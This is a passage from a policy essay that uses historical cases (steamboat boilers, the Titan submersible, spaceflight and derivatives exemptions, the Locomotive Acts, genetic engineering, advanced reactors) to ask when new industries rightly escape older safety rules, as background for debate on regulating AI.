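The test also worked without anyone knowing why boilers exploded. A boiler that can't hold cold water at one and a half times its working pressure is unsafe, whatever the reason, and it will leak or crack in the test rather than explode. So ignorance was a fair reason to put off detailed design rules in 1824, but not to put off testing. Amodei's case for learning about AI's dangers before writing detailed rules resembles what Congress did in 1830. The research was useful, but a law with a proper test came only 16 years after the experiments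 ended. Nearly 2,000 people died in explosions on the western rivers in those years.

The 1852 Act left enforcement to local officials, and this failed badly in April 1865. The *Sultana* was carrying more than 2,400 people up the Mississippi, far over its capacity, and most of them were Union soldiers just released from prison camps. A poorly patched boiler exploded near Memphis, probably killing more than 1,700 people. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a central authority, extended licensing to captains and mates, and let inspectors limit the number of passengers.

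The estimates by Langlois and colleagues stop in 1860, so they can't show what the 1871 Act achieved. *Boiler Wrecks* says that steamboat safety did not need massive reform again after that. But in 1904, a few weeks after a federal inspector passed the excursion steamer *General Slocum*, the ship burned in New York's East River and about a thousand people died, many of them wearing rotten life jackets.

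### The *Titan* submersible

OceanGate wanted to take paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. Most of *Titan*'s hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder, 13 centimetres thick, glued to titanium rings. Carbon fibre is lighter than steel or titanium, so the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush, expected a carbon-fibre submersible to carry more people and launch from more kinds of ship. The design was new, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the accident, knew of no recognised national or international standard for carbon-fibre submersible hulls.

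Deep-diving submersibles are usually certified, or "classed", by an independent classification society, which reviews the plans, watches the critical tests and then surveys the vessel periodically. According to NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), nine submersibles besides *Titan* could dive to 4,000 metres, all of them under a classification society or a military standard. One was *Limiting Factor*, an American two-seater rated to 11,000 metres. US law also required the Coast Guard to inspect any small submersible that carried even one paying passenger.

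OceanGate planned to have *Titan* classed but gave up in 2018. Rush decided it would take too long, and a former director of engineering said that Rush was under great pressure for money. In a 2019 blog post, *Why Isn't Titan Classed?*, the company said that classification societies would consider new designs but often took years because they had no standards for them. It complained that bringing outsiders up to speed on every innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation" (quoted in the Washington Examiner). It also wrote, "By definition, innovation is outside of an already accepted system" (quoted in Outside magazine).

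The post also argued that classification was not enough for safety, because an annual survey could not ensure that crews followed procedures on each dive. That is true, but it is a reason to check the operators as well as the hull. The complaint about missing standards is stronger, because certification needs a standard and none existed for this hull. But classification societies had a process for proving new technology, which involved more testing.

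Several people warned OceanGate in 2018. In January David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, reported "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in offcuts from *Titan*'s first hull, meaning that the layers were separating and the material had holes in it. He wanted a classification society to inspect the vessel. OceanGate fired him within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he dropped the complaint. Officials at the agency and the Coast Guard could not later recall any contact between the two agencies about the case.

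In March dozens of people in the submersible industry signed a letter to Rush, drafted by members of a Marine Technology Society committee. They warned that the "experimental" approach could have results ranging from minor to catastrophic. The society never formally sent the letter, but Rush saw a draft. He and the committee's chair "agreed to disagree", according to the Marine Technology Society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023). Rush told one of the signers that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable".

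OceanGate got around the law partly by relabeling its vessel and its customers. It called *Titan* an experimental vessel, although neither the Coast Guard nor the classification societies had such a category for vessels carrying passengers. It called its customers "mission specialists" and gave them small jobs such as cleaning. It also did not register *Titan* in any country and dived in international waters. The NTSB reports that a former technician raised the legal problem and that Rush said he would "buy himself a congressman" if the Coast Guard got in the way.

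Some of the gaps in the rules were real, though. The Coast Guard's guidance on passenger submersibles dated from 1993 and still used a definition that Congress had changed later that year. Both this guidance and the international guidelines were voluntary. The American guidance also suited deep diving badly, because it recommended staying within reach of rescuers, which meant 45 metres if the rescuers were ordinary divers. OceanGate had once discussed certifying another of its submersibles and found this limit unworkable. The rule needed adapting for deep water, perhaps by requiring a rescue vehicle on standby, which *Titan* did not have on the day it was lost.

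OceanGate's own tests showed that calculations for the new hull were unreliable. An early analysis predicted that a carbon-fibre cylinder would survive to 13,200 metres, but a one-third scale model imploded at 4,200. The company built a full-size hull anyway. In 2019, an employee found a crack in it after dives in which people had heard cracking. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's trip to the *Titanic* and soon lost his job as well. The company eventually scrapped the hull.

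A new analysis in 2020 predicted failure at 7,500 metres. One scale model imploded at 2,800 metres, and OceanGate stopped the test of another at 2,500 because it was about to fail. Neither would have reached the *Titanic*. Engineers blamed wrinkles in the carbon fibre and switched to building the hull in five separate layers glued together. They never made a scale model this way, and first used the new method on the hull that carried passengers.

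That hull did pass a pressure test in 2021, at a simulated 4,200 metres, but this was only about 9 per cent deeper than it was meant to dive. Congress had required a margin of 50 per cent for steamboat boilers in 1852. OceanGate could also learn little about wear from a single test. *Titan* reached the *Titanic* 13 times, and the company did not know how many dives the hull could take.

OceanGate relied instead on sensors that picked up the sound of cracking and measured how the hull deformed. It had set the alarm levels using earlier hulls made by other methods. On 15 July 2022, people in and near *Titan* heard a loud bang as the submersible came up from the wreck. Staff and customers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens". The alarm never went off on the next three dives,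 but the hull was already deforming differently near the surface. The NTSB found the change by plotting the measurements against depth, a standard method, whereas OceanGate had plotted them against time.

*Titan* then spent the freezing winter in a car park in Newfoundland, and the next season a ship towed it long distances across the open ocean. On 18 June 2023 it imploded at about 3,360 metres, killing all five people aboard, including Rush.

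The US Coast Guard (2025) published its findings in August 2025, with chapters on OceanGate's "toxic safety culture", its circumvention of the law and the weakness of the rules. The board held OceanGate and Rush primarily responsible and called the deaths preventable. It also found, according to the yachting magazine Dockwalk, that Boeing and a University of Washington laboratory had stopped working with OceanGate because it ignored their advice on testing. But the board's chair, Jason Neubauer, partly accepted the complaint about old rules. According to the shipping news site gCaptain, he asked for both stronger oversight and "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts".

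The NTSB's report followed in October. The board found that the probable cause was an inadequate engineering process that never established the hull's strength or durability, and that voluntary guidance and weak regulations contributed. It recommended that the Coast Guard commission an expert study of modern submersibles and then write binding rules based on the findings.

Classification might not have caught every fault in the hull, but it would have brought in a reviewer who did not need the money from the next expedition. An outsider watching the 2020 tests would surely have asked for a model made by the new method to survive testing before anyone boarded the full-size submersible. Decades of experience with familiar steel hulls let engineers predict their strength from a drawing, so makers can run fewer tests. OceanGate had no such experience to draw on, and its predictions were wrong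 by a factor of about three both times it compared them with a model. The hull's newness was therefore the best reason to test it more.

### Commercial spaceflight

In 2004 Congress barred the FAA, the US aviation regulator, from making rules to protect the people aboard commercial spacecraft. Unlike aircraft makers, spacecraft companies did not have to get their vehicles certified. The argument was that there were only a few vehicles, all very different, and almost no flights to learn from, so early rules might lock in the wrong design. The bar was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, until January 2028.

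The exemption is narrower than the one OceanGate gave itself. Companies must tell passengers about the risks in writing, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent. After a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss, the FAA may restrict the design or practice that caused it. Companies also need a licence to fly, which requires them to show that the danger to the public is very low. For a launch, the expected number of public casualties can't exceed one in ten thousand. Companies must carry insurance against claims from people on the ground.

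So Congress treated people who choose the risk differently from people who don't. There is a good case for this. An adult may climb a dangerous mountain, and perhaps should be free to ride a dangerous rocket, but people living under the flight path haven't agreed to the risk. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model wouldn't have agreed to the risk either.

Consent is worth less when passengers can't find out what they are agreeing to. *Titan*'s customers knew the trip was risky, but they did not know the hull had probably begun to come apart, and neither did OceanGate. A company can't include facts it hasn't discovered in a written warning, so passengers depend on somebody having done the tests.

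The line is also hard to apply, because the same mistake can endanger both groups. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot, who had unlocked part of the tail too early. Federal investigators found that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the craft against a single human error of this kind. They also found that the FAA's reviewers had struggled to tell questions about public safety, which they were allowed to ask, from questions about the success of the flight.

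The case for waiting was strong in 2004, when private companies had barely begun to fly people to space. It weakens with each flight, because the lack of experience was the whole reason for the exemption. Congress has set dates for the exemption to end but has never said how much experience would be enough.

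## Were over-the-counter derivatives too different for the rules on futures?

Four years before Congress exempted commercial spaceflight, it exempted over-the-counter derivatives for a similar reason. These are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a bond. Officials argued that rules designed for crop futures did not suit these contracts because the people signing them were professionals who could look after themselves. Most of them were professionals, but in 2008 the losses also threatened people who had never signed such a contract.

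### Futures and swaps

Suppose a company owes $10 million at an interest rate that follows the market. The rate is now 5 per cent, and the company fears it will rise. The company can agree to a one-year swap with a bank, in which it pays the bank a fixed 5.5 per cent on $10 million and the bank pays it the market rate on the same amount. If the market rate goes to 7 per cent, the loan costs $700,000, but the bank owes the company a net $150,000. If the rate falls to 4 per cent, the loan costs $400,000 and the company owes the bank $150,000. Either way, the company pays $550,000 in total. The two sides of the swap never exchange the $10 million, called the notional amount, so it greatly overstates what they stand to lose.

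Futures could do the same job, as Brooksley Born explained to a Senate committee in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (Born, 1998). She chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures. The company could sell Eurodollar futures, standard contracts whose price fell as interest rates rose. Each covered $1 million for three months, so the company would need 40. A rise in interest rates from 5.5 to 7 per cent would earn it $3,750 on each contract, or $150,000 in all.

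The law generally required futures to trade on a supervised exchange, where everyone could see the price. A clearinghouse stood between buyer and seller and paid one side if the other failed. To protect itself, it collected margin, a deposit that traders had to top up as prices moved against them. A trader who could not top up the deposit lost the position before the debt grew much larger. Brokers had to hold a minimum of capital, and large traders had to report their positions.

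None of this applied to the swap. If the bank failed, the company might never receive its $150,000. The two sides could agree on collateral, but they did not have to, and nobody else needed to know that the contract existed. In return, the company got a contract that matched the exact size and dates of its loan.

The CFTC had exempted most swaps from the futures rules in 1993, subject to conditions. Only institutions and rich individuals could take part. The main terms could not be standardised, each side had to take the other's creditworthiness into account, and the parties could not use a clearinghouse or anything like an exchange. In these conditions, the CFTC had written down the assumptions behind the exemption.

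### The dispute of 1998

By 1998 some of the assumptions were weakening. In May Born's agency, the CFTC, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a paper asking for comments. The agency noted that some swaps had become more standardised, that less sophisticated users had entered the market and that firms were proposing to clear swaps centrally. It proposed no rules in the paper, but asked whether the exemption should be looser or stricter, and whether dealers should have to register, hold capital and report. It also asked how much a self-regulatory organisation could do. Hassabis now wants an arrangement of that kind for AI, like FINRA's.

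The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly the same day. A month later they asked Congress to temporarily stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps. They objected partly on legal grounds. If swaps counted as futures, some, including certain swaps on shares, might be illegal because the CFTC had no power to exempt them. A party that lost money might then refuse to pay. This was a real defect in the law, but Congress could have declared the contracts valid and still required dealers to report them.

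Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, made the main argument for treating swaps differently in *The regulation of OTC derivatives* (1998). He pointed out that Congress had written the futures laws after speculators tried to corner the wheat market. A harvest is limited, so a trader can in principle buy up the supply and charge a high price to anyone who has promised to deliver grain. Nobody can do this with dollars or government bonds. Greenspan therefore found crop rules "wholly out of place" for financial contracts. The law also protected small investors, but swap dealers and their customers were professionals who checked each other's credit, demanded collateral and required dealers to have a credit rating of A or better.

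Lawrence Summers, then deputy Treasury secretary, agreed. In *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, he called the parties "eminently capable of protecting themselves" and said that supporters of new rules had to prove the need for them. He also warned that business was starting to move abroad. Notes of an officials' meeting that April, described in POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, record a fear that the market "could flee to London". The Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998) added that the futures laws dealt with brokers who had sole access to a market and traded for the public, whereas both sides of a swap had to agree to every term.

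Born accepted that customised swaps between well-capitalised firms might need less regulation. But she said Greenspan had described the purpose of the futures laws too narrowly. Financial contracts already made up almost 75 per cent of trading on the futures exchanges, and the rules there were also meant to stop one firm's failure from spreading. Some customers were also less capable than Summers suggested. Orange County in California had gone bankrupt after derivatives losses, and a government study had counted 360 cases of losses by users, more than half of which raised concerns about how dealers had sold the contracts. Ordinary people had money in the pension funds and insurers that bought derivatives.

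Greenspan himself had "no doubt derivatives losses will mushroom" in the next serious downturn, but saw no reason to question the market's stability. Two months later Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel laureates among its partners, nearly collapsed under losses on borrowed money and derivatives. Everybody involved was a professional, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared what a sudden failure would do to everyone else, so it arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to put in $3.6 billion.

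### The exemption of 2000

In October 1998, Congress restricted the CFTC's power to make rules on swaps. The restriction lasted about five months. The chairmen of the agriculture committees also asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the three agencies, to study the market. At a Senate hearing in 2000, Senator Richard Lugar recalled that the reasons for the request included the hedge fund's near collapse, Russia's default and the CFTC's paper.

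The President's Working Group on Financial Markets issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* in November 1999, after Born had left, and her successor signed it. The report put the notional value of over-the-counter contracts at $80 trillion, against $13.5 trillion for futures and options on exchanges. The group found "no compelling evidence of problems" with private swaps that would justify applying the futures rules to them. It unanimously recommended excluding swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law, except swaps on crops and other goods in limited supply.

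The group wanted Congress to allow supervised clearinghouses for swaps, because they could keep one firm's failure from damaging the rest, but it did not want to make clearing compulsory. It also recommended widening the exemption by dropping the condition that swaps could not be standardised, because many already had similar terms. The CFTC had instead seen standardisation as a reason to look at the exemption again.

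The report also discussed dealers that belonged to insurance companies and other firms outside banking and securities regulation. The group knew regulators had little power over these dealers, but they had a small share of the market and their trading partners seemed to be restraining them. It recommended only "continued monitoring" of them, without any new law.

In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which broadly followed the group's approach, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Bank regulators could still supervise banks that dealt in swaps, but the CFTC lost most of its power over the contracts themselves. The act also overrode state gambling laws, which might have applied to some of the contracts.

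### AIG

The notional value of the market grew to $673 trillion by June 2008, more than eight times the 1998 figure. Part of the growth came from credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Unlike an insurer, the seller did not have to keep reserves, and the buyer did not have to own the bond.

American International Group (AIG), an insurance company, sold these swaps through a subsidiary. Many of them covered securities made from subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) reports that other AIG executives were growing worried by 2005, but the subsidiary sold another $36 billion of credit default swaps that year. One later deal covered a security whose backing was 93 per cent subprime. In all, AIG sold about $79 billion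 of protection on mortgage-related securities.

AIG's contracts let buyers demand collateral if the securities lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell, so AIG could run out of cash before any bond defaulted. In July 2007 the bank Goldman Sachs asked for almost $2 billion. Other buyers followed, and in September 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which set off more demands than it could meet. The Federal Reserve rescued AIG, and taxpayers got a stake of about 80 per cent. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion. It later got the money back with a profit, which nobody could have counted on in 2008.

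### How much derivatives were to blame

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find out what had caused the crisis. In 2011 six of its ten members concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis, and they called the 2000 Act "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". Credit default swaps had made risky mortgage securities easier to sell and had let investors place several bets on the same mortgages, which multiplied the losses. When the crisis came, nobody knew who owed what to whom. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the New York Fed was still trying to get information about the bank's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

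The other four members disagreed. In their dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas listed ten essential causes, beginning with large inflows of cheap credit from abroad. They said that derivatives other than credit derivatives played no meaningful part, though they blamed AIG's failure partly on ineffective regulation. They also noted that large banks failed across Europe, many of them under stricter rules than America's. The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed American housing policy.

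The comparison with Europe weakens the case against American deregulation in general, but it provides little evidence about swaps. Gary Gensler, a later successor to Born as CFTC chairman, said in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that derivatives had "played a central role" in the crisis. But he also knew of no major country that had directly regulated the market in almost 30 years, so the European banks that failed had operated without such rules too.

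AIG had another problem besides its swaps. It had lent out bonds belonging to its insurance businesses and put much of the cash it received into mortgage securities, which fell sharply in value. According to a Mercatus Center paper, the usual account of AIG's fall leaves this out. The paper also quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who took the contrary view that the trouble came primarily from collateral calls on derivatives.

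Michel (2015), in *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess*, goes further and rejects the idea that swaps contributed to the crisis because they were unregulated. "Unregulated" is too strong a word, since banks that dealt in swaps had supervisors, and so did AIG, whose federal supervisor was a small agency for savings banks. But no rule required AIG to set money aside to cover the swaps it sold.

The dissenters are probably right that a crisis would have happened even without derivatives, since house prices would still have fallen and banks would still have borrowed too much. It is harder to argue that AIG would have needed a rescue on that scale if it had put up cash for its swaps from the start.

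### What was true in the claim

Officials were right that most swap users did not need the legal protections given to small investors, and that nobody could corner the market in dollars. In 1998 interest-rate and currency contracts made up 98 per cent of the over-the-counter market, and even the dissenters' strongest argument for derivatives concerns contracts like these. An exemption from the rules that protect small investors and prevent cornering was reasonable.

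But the futures rules also protected people outside the contract. When Summers listed the reasons for regulating financial instruments, he named manipulation and fraud against small investors. He left out the danger that one firm's default would bring down others, though he mentioned elsewhere that derivatives might worsen a crash. A party's expertise does little to reduce that danger, because an expert has no reason to pay to protect people outside the contract.

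The professionals did not always protect themselves either. AIG comfortably met Greenspan's test of an A rating until the day before its rescue. Its high rating let AIG sell credit protection without putting up much collateral at first, so buyers demanded cash later, when it was least able to pay. A clearinghouse would have required a deposit at the start of each contract.

The exemption also stayed in place after the facts behind it had changed. Credit derivatives were so small a part of the market in 1998 that the Working Group's breakdown did not list them, yet the Act's exemption covered them as they grew. Born had warned that if Congress took away the CFTC's powers, the agency would be unable to act in an emergency. Summers wanted proof that new rules were necessary, but regulators could not easily gather it from a market where nobody had to report trades.

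In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act brought back some of the rules on futures. Standardised swaps generally had to go through clearinghouses and trade on exchanges or similar platforms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012) explains that businesses hedging ordinary risks, like the company with the $10 million loan, could opt out of both requirements. But someone had to report even the exempt trades to a data repository or a regulator.

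Adapting the rules in this way suited swaps better than applying the full futures rules would have. AIG's contracts were custom-made and hard to price, so a clearinghouse might well have refused them. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, as the Working Group had pointed out, so somebody has to supervise the clearinghouse closely. Reporting and collateral rules don't require a standard contract, so regulators could have applied both to AIG in 2005, when it was still selling swaps.

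## When was an industry right that older rules did not fit it?

Some industries have been right that older rules did not fit them. Britain held early motor cars to walking pace because its law treated them as traction engines, and the United States judged reactors cooled by gas or molten salt under requirements written for water-cooled reactors. In both cases the government mostly changed the rules instead of dropping them. Genetic engineering, by contrast, began with special rules, which scientists wrote and then relaxed when experiments showed less danger than they had feared. Companies then argued that their products were not different and belonged under existing law.

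### Motor cars and the Locomotive Acts

In the 1860s, most horseless vehicles on British roads were steam traction engines, which hauled heavy loads and powered farm machinery. Some weighed 12 to 14 tons. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a law review note, draws on the parliamentary debate of 1865, in which members described fatal accidents, frightened horses, and engines nine feet wide on lanes twelve feet wide.

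An Act of 1861 had let these engines travel at 10 miles an hour in open country and 5 in towns. The Locomotive Act of 1865 cut the limits to 4 and 2. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. A driver who broke the rules risked a fine of up to £10.

Railway companies and the owners of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied for strict limits, so safety was not the only motive. Some members doubted that the limits would help. One of them, Ayrton, thought 10 miles an hour might be better than 2 in London, because a slow engine would obstruct the traffic for longer.

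Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 and let the walker stay as close as 20 yards ahead, but the speed limits were still in force when petrol cars arrived from the Continent in the 1890s. The law covered any vehicle that moved by steam or "any other than Animal Power", so a one-ton car had to follow the same rules as a fourteen-ton engine. Some motorists ignored the rules. In July 1895 Evelyn Ellis drove a French car 56 miles across southern England at an average of nearly 10 miles an hour. That autumn, magistrates in Surrey fined the inventor John Henry Knight for using his car without a locomotive licence.

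Britain's 1865 rules for road vehicles were based on the assumption that any vehicle not pulled by an animal was huge, heavy and alarming. This was roughly true at the time, but the petrol car made it false. The people who pointed this out were right, though many of them stood to gain. Frederick Simms, for example, had bought the British rights to Daimler's engines.

The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 adapted the older rules by creating a new class for vehicles weighing less than three tons. These vehicles did not need a person walking ahead and could travel at 14 miles an hour, though the government department in charge soon lowered the limit to 12. They had to carry a lamp at night and a bell or horn, and the department could make further rules about building and using them. Heavy engines stayed under the older rules because their weight had not changed.

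Commentators have long blamed the Locomotive Acts for Britain starting to make cars later than Germany, France and the United States. The law review note repeats this view without trying to prove it. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built the first practical petrol cars in Germany in the mid-1880s, so the Acts could have delayed British petrol cars by at most about ten years. They may have done more harm to lighter steam vehicles, which had to obey the strict limits for three decades.

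Cars soon proved dangerous in their own way. In 1903 Parliament required number plates, made reckless driving an offence and introduced driving licences, which anyone old enough could buy for five shillings without taking a test. It also raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour. In 1930 it abolished the limit for cars, since few drivers kept to it, and required drivers to insure against injuring other people. By then around 7,000 people a year were dying on British roads. In 1934 Parliament introduced a 30-mile-an-hour limit in towns and a test for new drivers. The motorists were right that the old rules did not fit cars, but Parliament took almost forty years to write a full set of new ones.

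The Locomotive Acts used a crude sign of danger, the lack of an animal pulling the vehicle, so they covered vehicles much less dangerous than traction engines. A crude sign can also make a law cover too little. California's SB 1047 had a computing threshold of 100 septillion operations as well as its cost threshold. According to the note, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released four months after the veto, took about 3 per cent of that computing. It still beat leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark.

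### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match precautions to each experiment's estimated danger and not to do a few experiments for now. The precautions included physical ones, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

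The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. According to McGarity and Bayer (1983), in *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies*, an institution that broke the guidelines could lose its federal money, a penalty the NIH had used only once by then. The guidelines did not bind companies, though several states and towns passed similar rules for private research. McGarity and Bayer also report that most scientists found the restraints reasonable and tried to follow them.

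Researchers then tested whether the fears were justified. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had wanted strict controls, studied the risks and changed his mind, and in 1977 he wrote to the director of the NIH to explain why. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, tested something close to the worst case by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. McGarity and Bayer report that, according to risk assessments, other common laboratory organisms were also unlikely to infect people or to pass their DNA to organisms that could.

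The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages as this evidence came in. In 1981 its director agreed with most scientists that the research looked less risky than it had before, but said some areas still had too little data to judge the risk. That September, a panel proposed lifting almost all requirements for most experiments. Many members of the public objected, and in early 1982 the NIH kept the guidelines in a looser form.

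The assumption that altered laboratory bacteria could easily survive in people and spread turned out to be wrong. The NIH adapted its guidelines and came close to exempting the safest experiments. Scientists had proposed both the restrictions and the relaxation. With steamboats, Congress had paid for research first and left boilers without a proper test for decades. Here the precautions came first, and research then showed which of them were unnecessary. The precautions delayed some harmless work, but researchers could test the main fear in a few years, and the NIH could amend its guidelines without waiting for Congress. That partly answers Amodei's worry that early rules on AI would be hard to correct, provided that an agency writes the details.

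By the early 1980s, companies were using engineered bacteria to make commercial products. McGarity and Bayer argued that federal agencies should assess these products before use, under existing laws on drugs, pesticides, chemicals and workplaces. They wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to hire the experts it would need, and Congress to write a new law if the existing ones proved too weak.

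Drug law turned out to suit the new products well. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made with engineered bacteria. Regulators could check the insulin's purity and study its effects on patients, as they would with any other drug. Using bacteria instead of pigs as the source made little difference to those tests.

In June 1986 the White House's science office extended this approach to the whole industry in the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It held that existing laws were mostly adequate and that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics rather than how it was made. The FDA would regulate food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture crops, and the EPA pesticides and most other microbes.

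Most companies supported this. They argued that genetic engineering was a more precise kind of breeding, and that a special law would burden safe products and frighten customers. They still accepted some regulation. Monsanto, which was developing engineered crops, pressed the government to regulate them because approval from a trusted agency would reassure the public. The industry argued the opposite of the novelty claim, but it too had a commercial reason. Sacks similarly argues that ordinary product liability is enough for AI.

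Critics replied that the old laws contained assumptions of their own. The Department of Agriculture's powers came from laws against plant pests, so it covered an engineered plant mainly if the developer had used DNA from a pest. In the 1980s that included most engineered crops, because developers usually used a bacterium that causes plant disease to carry genes into the plant. Later methods did not need the bacterium. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant lawn grass from the company Scotts, which had shot the genes into the plant and used no pest DNA. The department had regulated field trials of an earlier herbicide-resistant grass from Scotts, whose likely harm was similar, because that grass contained pest DNA. The earlier grass escaped from its trials in Oregon in 2003 and spread.

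Critics also objected that food companies voluntarily consulted the FDA about most engineered crops, and that the Department of Agriculture promoted the farming it was supposed to regulate. The European Union agreed with the critics and in 1990 required special approval before anyone released a genetically modified organism.

The companies have turned out to be mostly right about food. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence and found no sign that engineered crops on the market were riskier to eat than others. The critics were right about the gaps. Judging a product by what it is makes sense, but a law that covers only products made in a certain way can't do this. The framework adapted existing laws to a new industry, and some needed more adapting than the White House thought.

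### Reactors that do not use water

All of America's commercial power reactors are light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor wrote their rules around this type. One requirement limits how hot the metal tubes around the fuel may get if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. A reactor with its fuel dissolved in molten salt has no such tubes, and a reactor cooled by helium has no cooling water. Other requirements were written for large plants. Operators generally had to plan for the effects of an emergency up to about 10 miles from the plant, which may be excessive for a reactor a thousandth of the usual size.

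Bloomberg Law's *Push for Small Nuclear Reactors Runs Into Regulators' Old Rules* (2022) describes the industry's complaints. Amy Roma, a lawyer who had worked on dozens of licence applications, called the rules "a square peg in a round hole" for the new designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also wanted data from similar plants, which nobody had built in the United States. A developer could ask for an exemption from any requirement that made no sense for its design, but had to justify each one. NuScale's small reactor needed 17 exemptions, even though it was cooled by water like existing US plants. One was from a requirement for backup electricity, which NuScale said its reactor did not need because it would cool itself.

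The NRC had considered new rules several times and decided against them. Stephen Burns, who chaired it from 2015 to 2017, told Bloomberg Law that nobody knew who would apply, and that the agency was reluctant to spend money on rules for reactors that might never be built. This was reasonable, but it left the first developers to deal with rules that did not fit their reactors. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a licensing framework open to any kind of reactor by the end of 2027.

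Opponents feared that new rules would be weaker. Geoff Fettus, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, promised to fight any attempt to loosen the rules. Environmental groups pointed out that even a very small reactor contains enough radioactive material to contaminate its surroundings. On this view, a reactor's small size can justify a smaller emergency zone, but not an exemption from showing what an accident would do.

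The NRC's new framework, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), usually called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. It sets safety standards for any type of reactor and lets developers use risk analysis, including numerical risk targets, to decide which features their design needs. Its security requirements vary with the danger. When it announced the rule, the NRC (2026) said that applicants would no longer need exemptions from requirements based on light-water reactors. The framework is optional, and developers can still apply under the older rules (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026).

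The agency took more than five years to write Part 53. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that some people in the industry thought the earlier drafts too rigid and others called them unusable. A regulator can accept that its old rules don't fit and still write new ones that are just as hard to follow. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expects the agency to approve designs within 18 months under the final version, and the cost of an application to fall by at least half. A draft analysis from 2023 estimated savings of $54 million to $68 million for a single applicant and the agency. These figures are the agency's own forecasts.

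The old rules were less of a barrier than the industry's complaints suggested. In November 2026 the NRC allowed a company to build four helium-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical works in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) calls it the first American construction permit for a reactor of this kind in nearly 60 years. But the company had applied under Part 50, which dates from 1956. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that the application generally followed the agency's guidance for reactors not cooled by water, with "acceptable variances". An independent advisory committee separately reviewed the novel parts of the design. The NRC could therefore apply the older rules to an unfamiliar reactor by adapting them case by case, so Part 53 should mainly save time and money.

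The older rules assumed that a reactor would be large and cooled by water, and that assumption failed. Developers asked for rules without it, Congress ordered them, and the NRC wrote them. The new rules adapted the older ones, because developers still have to demonstrate that their reactors are safe.

The NRC is now also changing its rules because President Trump signed an executive order in May 2025 telling it to license reactors faster. Under this order, it proposed a 553-page rewrite of its licensing rules in the summer of 2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, thought the rewrite might be the most consequential in a generation. In September the agency proposed a further overhaul that also covers the oversight of reactors, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. Faster reviews may be just as thorough, but the poor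 fit between rules for water-cooled reactors and gas-cooled designs is no evidence that they will be, so relaxing the rules for all reactors needs a separate argument.

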